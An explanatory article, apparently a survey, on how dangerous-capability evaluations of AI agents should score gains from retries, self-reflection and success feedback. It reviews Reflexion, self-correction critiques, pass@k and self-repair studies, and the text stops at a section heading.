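# Counting gains from repeated self-reflection in dangerous-capability evaluations

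## What it means to count gains from repeated attempts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or materially help with, something seriously harmful, such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. Many of these models now work as agents that run commands, read the results and choose a next step. An agent that fails a task can often try again, and evaluators can have it first write down what went wrong. Success rates often rise over several such attempts, and evaluators have to decide whether and how to count that gain when they assess what the model can do.

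In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise in which the solver looks for a hidden string, the "flag", and finding it proves success at once. The task includes a file of scrambled text. On its first attempt, the model treats the text as an ordinary encoding, gets nonsense and submits a guess, which the scoring program rejects. The model then writes in a short note that the text keeps the word lengths of English, so it is probably a cipher with a short repeating key. The second attempt starts from that note but fails because the model has the wrong key length. The model adds this error to the note. On the third attempt, it recovers the key, reads the flag and submits it.

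The evaluator now has to fill in one cell of a results table. "Failure" is accurate for the first attempt and "success" for the third. She could also write "one in three" or give the model partial credit. The right entry depends on how people will use the table.

### What the evaluations are for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) says that developers need to know both whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations address only the first question. Their results inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, whether to release the model and with what guardrails, how tightly to secure it, and what to report to outsiders. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming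 that somebody misuses it or that its own aims are bad. The CTF case is about capability in this sense, so a refusal by the same model to help an attacker would be a separate finding.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in safety testing, uses the running example of an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of a system that might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The paper derives a description of the threat from that decision, then the capabilities an attacker would need from the model, and then a threshold above which those capabilities count as dangerous. If the threshold is half the tasks in a test set, a scoring rule that raises the same model's score from 40 to 60 per cent changes the decision.

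Such a test can wrongly find that a model has a dangerous capability, which leads the developer to delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily, costing money and annoying users. It can also wrongly find that the model lacks the capability, which leads the developer to release it without safeguards it needed. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall them. The second error is usually worse, and it is easy to make because a model can fail an attempt for many reasons besides inability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may fail simply because it ran out of computing budget. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests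 "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

### Elicitation and scaffolds

To avoid wrongly concluding that a model cannot do something, evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance. METR (2024), an organisation that tests the autonomous abilities of AI models, warns that results can easily mislead without elicitation, and that much stronger capabilities may remain hidden even after some elicitation.

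European rules also cover elicitation. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and explains that its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and to match the tools and software that its expected users will have. They also agree to give testers enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower an estimate. Attackers may still try harder than testers. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer concedes this and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative.

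Much of elicitation is work on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions. In early 2024 METR compared several scaffolds on a set of 195 moderately easy tasks. The simplest let the model run commands and do little else. The most elaborate added browsing and file editing, generated eight candidate actions at every step and used a second model to choose among them. With the simplest scaffold, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5 per cent of the tasks. After OpenAI's further training, GPT-4 succeeded on 30 per cent with the same scaffold and 38 per cent with the most elaborate one, but METR did not find the difference between the two scaffolds statistically significant. The models are long out of date, but the comparison shows why a score measures a model and its set-up together. A loop that stores the model's notes and starts the next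 attempt from them is also part of the scaffold.

METR also published guidelines on which failures an evaluator should correct. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy, general fix and does not reflect underlying ability. A bug that cuts off the instructions is spurious, and so is a refusal on ethical grounds, since a little extra training would probably remove it. METR also counts it as spurious when an agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, still count as failures if the evaluator's work on practice tasks has not fixed them.

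In the first attempt in the CTF case, the model made one error that looks spurious, rushing to submit a guess, and one that looks real, misreading the text. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them, so they do not settle how to score the case.

### Four ways to do better on a later attempt

The invented model did better on its third attempt than on its first. At least four things could have produced the improvement, alone or together.

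The model may simply have had more tries. A model with some chance of success on each attempt will probably succeed if it gets enough of them, even if it learns nothing from them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an outer loop that restarts the agent up to *k* times and clears its memory before each start, so nothing passes from one attempt to the next. The improvement then depends on how varied the attempts are and on having some way to recognise a correct one. To find out whether more tries explain the CTF result, the evaluator could run the task three times from the beginning, without the note, and repeat that set of three runs often enough to average out luck.

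A longer single run differs from repeated attempts. Within each attempt, the agent that Wei and colleagues describe runs an inner loop of up to *N* rounds. In each round it acts and sees the result, and it remembers both. Raising *N* gives it time to follow up a clue or abandon a bad idea, although Wei and colleagues note that an agent sometimes gets stuck issuing the same command, in which case extra rounds do little. Three attempts in the CTF case also use more computing than one. A fair comparison is therefore one uninterrupted run with the same total token budget, the cap on the amount of text that a model may read and write.

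When the scoring program rejected the first guess, it gave the model a success signal, which is information from outside the model on whether an attempt was right. Whatever produces the signal is a verifier, and a signal that is always correct is called "oracle feedback". Even a bare "wrong" helps a good deal, because it keeps the model from stopping at a bad answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without this signal. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved" and carried on.

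Some tests give the agent much more information between attempts. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, an agent allowed one submission gets no feedback. An agent allowed two gets a diagnosis based on the scoring rubric if its first submission fails. If the second agent scores higher, the difference includes the effects of both the extra try and the diagnosis, and comparing the two scores cannot separate them.

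In the strict sense, self-reflection is text that a model writes to diagnose its earlier attempt and reads before the next one. The note about the cipher is an example, and *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early systematic version. Wei and colleagues study a related method, in which the model revises its own starting prompt after reading its latest failed run and its earlier revisions. To isolate the effect of reflection, an evaluator has to compare runs with and without the note while keeping everything else the same, including the number of attempts, the amount of compute and the success signal.

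In practice, reflection is hard to separate from other sources of gain. A model in the middle of a long run may notice a mistake and write about it without being told to reflect. McFadyen and colleagues invited their models, between submissions, either to refine the previous answer or to try a substantially different approach. A gain in their runs can therefore combine the effects of reflection, a fresh try and extra computing in unknown proportions. With oracle feedback, the gain also includes the effect of that feedback.

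All four differ from training, which changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues include one form of training, called self-training, in which an attacker collects an agent's successful solutions to practice tasks and trains the model further on them. The changes this makes to the model remain after the task ends. Self-reflection leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the note removes its effect.

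The CTF case concerns within-task gain, the rise in success on the same task from the first attempt to a later one. A note that gives the length of one cipher's key is useless on the next file. Within-task gain is also distinct from gain that comes from memory passed between tasks. In another procedure that Wei and colleagues study, a model rewrites the agent's general workflow, its sequence of planning and tool use, according to how well earlier versions did on practice tasks. The attacker then applies the new workflow to new targets. The weights stay fixed here as well, but the improvement is meant to carry over to new tasks.

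### How to score several answers

Suppose a model hands in five answers to one question during a single run, and only the third is right.

Any-correct scoring credits a run if any of its submissions was right, so this run succeeds because its third answer was correct. Last-answer scoring counts only the final submission, so the run fails because its fifth and last answer was wrong. Any-correct scoring requires the model to produce the right answer at some point, and last-answer scoring also requires it to recognise that answer and keep it. A user who can check answers, for instance by trying each one on a locked file, would find the third. Someone who can't check them would probably take the fifth.

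With oracle feedback, any-correct scoring and last-answer scoring give the same result. If the model learns that its third answer is correct and the run stops there, the third answer is also the last. The choice of rule therefore matters most in runs without a reliable success signal. McFadyen and colleagues use any-correct scoring for their main results, except on a medical benchmark that gives partial credit, where they use the maximum score. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, they scored the first or the last submission instead and called this "arguably more representative of real-world use". This lowered results on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical benchmark, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. Results did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, because models that found a correct answer kept it.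 A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the gap on some benchmarks, so a user without an answer key may be able to obtain some of the gains that any-correct scoring counts.

The third common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Evaluators usually estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate, which Wei and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues (2021), is

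pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Had the five answers come from five separate attempts, *n* would be 5 and *c* would be 1. Pass@1 would then be 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. For pass@3 there are ten possible groups of three attempts, four of which miss the correct one, so the estimate is 0.6. Pass@5 is 1, the same credit that any-correct scoring gives.

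The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, but with self-reflection, later attempts depend on earlier ones. In the CTF case, the third attempt drew on the failure of the first two, so the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt would not describe any procedure that was run. When attempts build on each other, the evaluator has to run the whole sequence many times and record how often the model has succeeded by the first attempt, by the second, and so on. The evaluator can then compare these rates with ordinary pass@k, calculated from attempts with no shared memory.

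### Measurement and judgment

An evaluator who must report a single result has two questions to answer. The first is how large the within-task gain is, and how much of it comes from the model's notes rather than from extra tries, extra computing or the scorer's verdict. Experiments can answer that at least roughly. The second is whether to include the gain in an estimate of the deployed model's hazardous abilities, which is a matter of judgment.

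Even if experiments show that the notes account for the entire gain, evaluators still have to judge how much the gain matters for a real threat. The real counterpart of the task might be a login page that locks the account after repeated failures. Wei and colleagues give this as one example of a "stateful" environment, which keeps the effects of earlier attempts and which nobody can reset. An attacker there may never get a third attempt, in which case the gain hardly matters for that threat, even if it came from genuine reflection.

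Now suppose the reverse, that the gain comes entirely from the extra attempts and not from the notes. If the attacker has copied the target program to his own machine, he can restore it after every failure and pay only for computing time. He gets the full benefit of the later attempts, even though the model has learned nothing from the earlier ones.

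## The first reflection experiments and the role of the success signal

Much of the early evidence on whether a model's notes add anything beyond the benefit of extra tries dates from 2023, when Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household games, trivia questions, online shopping and programming problems. They mostly used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores do not describe any current system. The experiments are still useful because the agents got feedback from several sources, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the source.

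### The Reflexion loop

A Reflexion agent has three components. The actor attempts the task. The evaluator, which can be a language model or a few lines of code, scores the attempt. The self-reflection model then reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do instead.

The software stores the note in a memory that holds one to three notes, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text. It then resets the task, and the actor starts again with the notes in its context. In programming tasks, the actor also sees its previous code and the test results. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

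A bare "failure" signal after thirty actions does not show which action caused the failure. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to rewards, usually needs many examples to work that out. In Reflexion, the model tries to name the faulty step in words after a single failure.

One of the published runs takes place in AlfWorld, a collection of text-only rooms where an agent moves about and handles objects. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent searches the drawers and then finds a mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp. It picks up the mug, tries to walk to desk 1, where it already is, and then moves on to desk 2. There it writes that it has found a lamp, although the list of objects on desk 2 doesn't include one. It tries twice to switch the lamp on, but nothing happens, and the run fails.

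In its note, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds, although it takes the mug before switching on the lamp, against its own advice. The useful part of the note is the lamp's location, which is still correct because the game has put everything back in the same place. A note can therefore help even when its diagnosis of the failure is poor.

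### Results by source of feedback

AlfWorld signals when an agent has completed a task but not when it has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The rule depends only on the agent's behaviour and needs no answer key. Over 12 trials, the agent with notes solved 130 of 134 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than a baseline agent's.

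The baseline agent also restarted whenever the rule ended an attempt, but it wrote no notes and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Extra tries alone therefore do not explain the difference. But the agent with notes used more text in each trial, so the two agents' budgets were not equal.

In HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback was much stronger. After each trial, a program compared the agent's answer with the answer key and reported whether it matched, which is known as oracle feedback. The agent could keep trying until it had failed the same question three times in a row. With search access, GPT-4's score on 100 questions rose from 39 to 51 per cent. When the researchers supplied the relevant passages, it rose from 68 to 80 per cent. Baseline agents that retried without notes did not solve any question they had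 failed the first time.

Shinn and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent reread the record of its latest attempt but did not write a reflection on it. Adding the written reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points. Since both versions had the answer key, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reflection, although the 8-point gain represents only eight questions.

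In the programming experiments, the model wrote up to six tests for each problem, and the software ran its code against them. The loop used no answer key and none of the benchmark's own tests. If the code failed one of the model's tests, the model wrote a note and revised the code. If the code passed them all, the agent submitted it to be scored on the benchmark's hidden tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions that a model writes from descriptions, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1 to 91.0 per cent. The researchers reported this as pass@1 because the agent made only one official submission, however many drafts it had discarded.

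| Task | Source of feedback | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 tasks | Hand-written rule; the game confirms completion | about 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with search | Answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests written by the model | 60.0% | 68.0% |
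| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests written by the model | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Leetcode, 40 hard problems | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The only fall in the table is on the Python version of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, and it shows the effect of an unreliable verifier. When code passed every test the model had written, it was still wrong 16.3 per cent of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. Tests that accept wrong code do more damage than tests that reject correct code, because the loop ends and the agent submits the mistake, whereas after a false rejection the model can look again and keep the code.

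Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were not helpful. They attribute this to the shop's search engine, which handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent needed to try more varied searches than it did. StarChat-beta, a small and weak open model, averaged 26 per cent on HumanEval over eight trials both with and without Reflexion. The researchers conclude that only stronger models can write useful corrections.

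### Separating the tests from the notes

Shinn and colleagues measured what the tests and notes each contributed by removing each in turn on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, which they had translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent of the problems in a single draft and 68 per cent with the full method.

With reflection but no tests, the agent's score fell to 52 per cent. It could not tell whether its current code was right, so it went through every round of revision and damaged code that had been correct.

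When the model had tests but wrote no reflection, its score stayed at 60 per cent. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's revisions did not fix them. Shinn and colleagues take this as evidence against debugging by blind trial and error on hard problems.

These results cannot be used to divide the 8-point gain between reflection and feedback. Reflection alone lowered the score by 8 points, tests alone added nothing, and the two together added 8, so the gain required both. The evidence is also thin, because 8 points on 50 problems is only four problems, and chance could produce a difference of that size.

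### The objection about answer keys

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains, including those on HotPotQA, came from using the answer key. They tested this by running the same procedure with and without the key. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped the process as soon as one was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

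Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With the answer key, its score rose from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent, a gain of four correct answers. Without the key, it fell to 91.5 per cent after one round and 89.0 per cent after two, thirteen fewer correct answers than at the start. They also tested GPT-4 on the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiment, which it now had to answer from memory. Its score rose from 49 to 59 per cent with the key. Without the key, it stayed at 49 per cent after one round and fell to 43 per cent after two.

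Some simple arithmetic explains the difference. After a revision,

final accuracy = first accuracy + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

When a program stops the process at the first right answer, the last term is zero, so the score can't fall even if the model changes its answers at random. On a multiple-choice question, each rejection also rules out an option. Without the answer key, the model can change correct answers to wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 did this on GSM8K more often than it corrected wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked plausible and that the request for a review pushed the model to switch.

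The wording of that request also mattered. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, scored 62 per cent on GSM8K with its first answers. One round of review lowered this to 43.5 per cent when the researchers asked the model to report any serious problems, but only to 58 per cent when they asked it to verify its answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not beat its first-answer score with any of the three wordings the researchers tried.

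Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains in Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text. One task was to write a passage using a long list of concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 included 53.0 per cent of the concepts, and self-correction raised this to 61.1 per cent. When the researchers put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8 per cent before self-correction, which then lowered the figure to 75.1 per cent. Evaluators could make the same mistake if their reflection prompt contains a hint that the original instructions leave out.

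A request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, removed that cue. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, commented on each answer and then produced a final answer from the whole set. Accuracy on HotPotQA, which the researchers checked by hand, fell from 80.3 to 76.2 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, reflection raised an automatic quality score from 66.8 to 72.8. When the model saw the four answers without the comments, the TruthfulQA score was only 60.7, so the comments produced the gain. On HotPotQA, reflection helped mainly when most of the first answers were wrong, but on hard questions it helped over a wider range of first-answer accuracy. Dangerous-capability evaluations often use hard tasks that models fail at first, so the overall averages may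 understate how much reflection can help in them.

### How far the objection applies to Reflexion

The objection applies to the HotPotQA experiment, in which the agent learned from the answer key whether to continue. That experiment still shows, more narrowly, that written reflections help when the agent already knows it has failed. The objection doesn't apply to HumanEval, where the model wrote the tests and the only new information came from running the code. Huang and colleagues accept this kind of feedback, and describe a code executor as a perfect verifier when a programming problem comes with tests that specify the intended behaviour. Reflexion's verifier was weaker because its tests could be wrong, but it still produced a gain on most of the programming sets.

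The objection also mostly does not apply to AlfWorld, because its rule for detecting failure needs no answer key, although the game does confirm success. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They class the HotPotQA runs as "oracle" and therefore unrealistic, and the game and programming runs as a fair use of external tools. They consider the programming runs fair because a code interpreter cannot easily improve a program before the model has written it.

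The survey concludes that no earlier work had shown successful self-correction from a model merely prompted to criticise itself, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It also concludes that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, and that it works after large-scale fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Many of the studies it covers used more than 100,000 training examples for fine-tuning.

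Kamoi and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in self-correction is producing the feedback, since models can usually improve an answer once they have reliable criticism of it. Unaided self-correction suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

The case against oracle feedback also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. That is true of school arithmetic, but an attacker who tries passwords on a locked file gets a success signal without already knowing the password.

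### Unaided self-correction in newer models

The models in these early studies had not been trained, as later "reasoning" models are, to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test without outside feedback on newer models, including some reasoning models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and gave a revised one.

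The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, logic puzzles in which the solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, only two of the five models improved by a statistically significant amount. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which each model's revision changed the result.

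| Model | Logic puzzles: wrong to right | Logic puzzles: right to wrong | BBEH multiple choice: wrong to right | BBEH multiple choice: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.93 |

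Claude Haiku 4.5's measured gain depends heavily on the scoring rule. The model scored 35.0 per cent on the BBEH questions before revision and 34.5 per cent after, so it gained nothing under last-answer scoring. Under any-correct scoring, or if an answer key were used to stop revision once an answer was correct, the same pairs of answers would score 47.75 per cent, an apparent gain of almost 13 points.

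On the logic puzzles, the models rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which agrees with Kamoi and colleagues' point about tasks that are easy to check. Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the tasks within BBEH. They had two other language models rate how easy each task was to verify, and the average gain was larger on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). They did not compare revision with a fresh answer or a vote among several answers, so the gains they report combine the effects of reflection and extra computation.

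A second look can also lower a model's score when a task has no clear test of success. In Codenames, a word game, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When it could revise its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved at least slightly.

Reasoning models also reflect while producing a single answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer. More than 90 per cent of the later reflections did not change the answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Final accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the first candidate. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones.

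Such models may still catch a mistake before they reach any candidate answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors partway through a model's reasoning and let it continue. Models could recover within the same answer, even without special training for reasoning. A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself, so the experiment shows that models can correct errors but not how often this helps in practice. For small models, however, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction went with lower accuracy beyond a certain point, in reasoning models as well as others.

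### Reflection as part of training

Developers can also use reflection to produce training data, then run the trained model without it. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2 agents. An agent attempted practice tasks, and a second model, the reflector, used feedback from the environment to correct each failed attempt. The researchers trained the agent on its own successful attempts and the corrections that succeeded. In the final test, the agent worked without reflection.

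On AlfWorld, the untrained agent succeeded in 8.9 per cent of unseen environments. Training it on its own successes raised this to 37.3 per cent, and adding the reflector's corrections raised it to 51.4 per cent. The last 14 points came from reflection during training, although the agent no longer used a reflector when it was tested. On HotPotQA, Dou and colleagues also tried replacing the reflector's corrections with more samples from the agent, but this solved fewer of the practice questions and produced a weaker agent.

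A separate experiment on HotPotQA used reflection during the test itself. An agent's score rose from 27.6 per cent to 32.0 per cent when it took a vote among three ordinary answers and three reflected ones. A vote among six ordinary answers reached 30.8 per cent. When the answer key replaced the vote, the mixed set reached 36.8 per cent. Replacing half of the ordinary answers with reflected ones therefore added about 1 point, and using the key added about 5 more.

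In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of the idea to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They built 557 simulated environments in which tools sometimes fail and had nine models attempt tasks in them. They then compared successful runs with failed ones to extract 1,170 short rules for recovering from particular kinds of error.

To produce training examples, the researchers rewound a failed run to just before its first mistake and showed the model a relevant rule. If the continuation completed the task, they kept it and deleted the rule from the stored example before training on it. The model thus learned to recover without a reminder. Further reinforcement learning then exposed it to more tool failures.

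The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the original model and 44.7 for the original model with Reflexion. On one of the five, VitaBench, Reflexion lowered the original model's score from 11.4 to 6.8, while the trained model scored 17.5.

Only part of the improvement comes from reflection. Agent-World, a rival method that also trains Qwen3-8B in a wide range of simulated environments but without these recovery examples, reached 53.6. When Dong and colleagues removed the examples of self-repair, the model's scores on the two parts of a benchmark with deliberately unreliable tools and users fell from 45.9 to 41.3 and from 12.3 to 8.9.

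Trained-in reflection can therefore raise a first-attempt score. If a tool fails halfway through a run and the model diagnoses the problem and completes the task another way, the evaluator records one successful attempt. So evaluators cannot add the 11-point gain that Reflexion produced with GPT-4 on HumanEval to a newer model's first-attempt score, because training may already have built some of that gain into the score. To estimate what further reflection would add, they have to measure the new model's own first and later attempts.

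The gain left after such training is harder to estimate. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained less from revision than most of the other models they tested, and suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning. It also had fewer errors to correct. Measuring repairs as a share of initially wrong answers adjusts for this, but the results are mixed. On the BBEH questions without multiple-choice options, Gemini repaired about 9 per cent of its wrong answers, while the other models repaired 14 to 24 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions it repaired 25 per cent, more than all but one of the others.

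Training cannot give a model information that becomes available only after an attempt, such as a scoring program's verdict on a submitted flag. Gains that depend on this information may therefore last longer than gains from a model rereading its own work. Researchers could test this by letting the same model retry tasks with and without a success signal, before and after reflection training.

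## Reflection compared with simply trying again

An agent that keeps no memory of its failures will still solve more tasks in five attempts than in one. Before crediting any of a reflecting agent's gain to reflection, an evaluator has to work out how much of it the extra attempts alone would have produced.

### The chance of succeeding at least once

Suppose an agent has failed a task *j* − 1 times, and let q_j be its chance of success on attempt *j*. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

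1 − ∏(1 − q_j) = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_k)

Each bracket is the chance that one more attempt fails, so the product is the chance that they all do. If the attempts are independent, every q_j has the same value *p*, and the formula shortens to

1 − (1 − p)^k

This rises with every attempt as long as *p* is between zero and one, so a rising success rate is not evidence of learning. Reflection has an effect only if it moves q_j away from *p*.

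Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and a 0.02 chance on the harder half. With one attempt per task, it solves 26% of them on average. With five attempts per task and no reflection, it solves 53%, although it has learned nothing. If reflection raises the chance on the hard tasks to 0.10 from the second attempt on and doesn't change the chance on the easy ones, the agent solves 66% with five attempts.

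| Procedure | Easy half | Hard half | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Five plain attempts | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Ten plain attempts | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Five attempts with reflection | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

An evaluator who compared only the first attempt with the fifth would report a rise of 40 points, of which 27 come from the extra attempts and 13 from reflection. Reflective attempts also use more text, because the agent has to write its notes and read them again. If they use twice as much text as plain attempts, the five reflective attempts should be compared with ten plain ones, which reach 0.59, and the gain from reflection is 7 points. It would take 20 plain attempts to overtake the reflective agent, so with these numbers reflection is the better use of text until each reflective attempt uses about four times as much as a plain one.

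Averages over a mixed set of tasks can mislead in other ways. With the average success rate of 0.26, the formula for independent attempts predicts 0.78 after five attempts. The true figure is only 0.53, because most early successes come from easy tasks that soon run out. An evaluator who expected 0.78 might conclude that the agent was getting worse.

The success rate among the tasks still unsolved is no better a guide. The plain agent's rate falls from 26 per cent on the first attempt to 18, 12, 8 and 5 per cent on the next four, although its chance of solving each task stays the same. The reflective agent's rate also falls, to 24, 19, 15 and 13 per cent, even though reflection has made it five times as likely to solve each hard task. The difference is visible only when the agents are compared on the same tasks, with and without notes.

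### Why pass@k does not fit reflective attempts

Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimator from the first section in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because putting the observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average. Overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the first section's example of one success in five attempts, this formula gives 0.49 for pass@3 instead of 0.6. Researchers usually record many more attempts than five. *CodeGen* (2022), for example, used 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

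More samples do not make the estimator suitable for reflective attempts. If the first attempt at a task always fails and the second always succeeds because of the note, ten runs of two attempts produce 20 attempts and 10 successes. Pooling them gives a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@2 of 0.76, but the agent's actual success rates are 0 on the first attempt and 1 by the second. The estimator averages over every possible pair of attempts, including two first attempts or two second attempts, which never occur together in a run.

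The remedy is to treat each whole sequence as one sample. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) does this for programs that a model repairs after they fail. The model writes several programs for one problem, and software runs each against the problem's tests. For every program that fails, the model reads the error message, explains the fault and writes a repaired version. The first programs and all their repairs form a "repair tree", which counts as a success if any program in it passes. The paper compares each tree with an equal number of programs that the same model wrote from scratch.

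Two methods that generate the same number of programs can still use different numbers of tokens, because repair also generates explanations. Olausson and colleagues point out that ignoring the explanation tokens could make repair look better than it is. They therefore repeated the analysis with a measure they call pass@t, which relates the success rate to the total number of tokens in the tree, and found the same overall trends.

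### Repairing old programs or writing new ones

The result depended on how the budget was split between first programs and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition problems, GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs. Ten first programs with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh programs. The best split the researchers tried had a success rate about 1.08 times that of fresh programs.

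The benefit of repair also depended on the difficulty of the problem. GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on APPS as a whole, but on the competition problems its success rate was up to 34 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with fresh programs. Even so, Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would do better, because a model is better at repairing programs for easy problems but also more likely to solve those problems by starting again.

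Both methods had the full set of tests, so the success signal cannot explain the difference between them. This makes the study a fairer test of reflection than most of the 2023 experiments, though its models are long out of date. The study also covers only short Python programs with ready-made tests, and ordinary software work often lacks such tests.

### How a wrong diagnosis does damage

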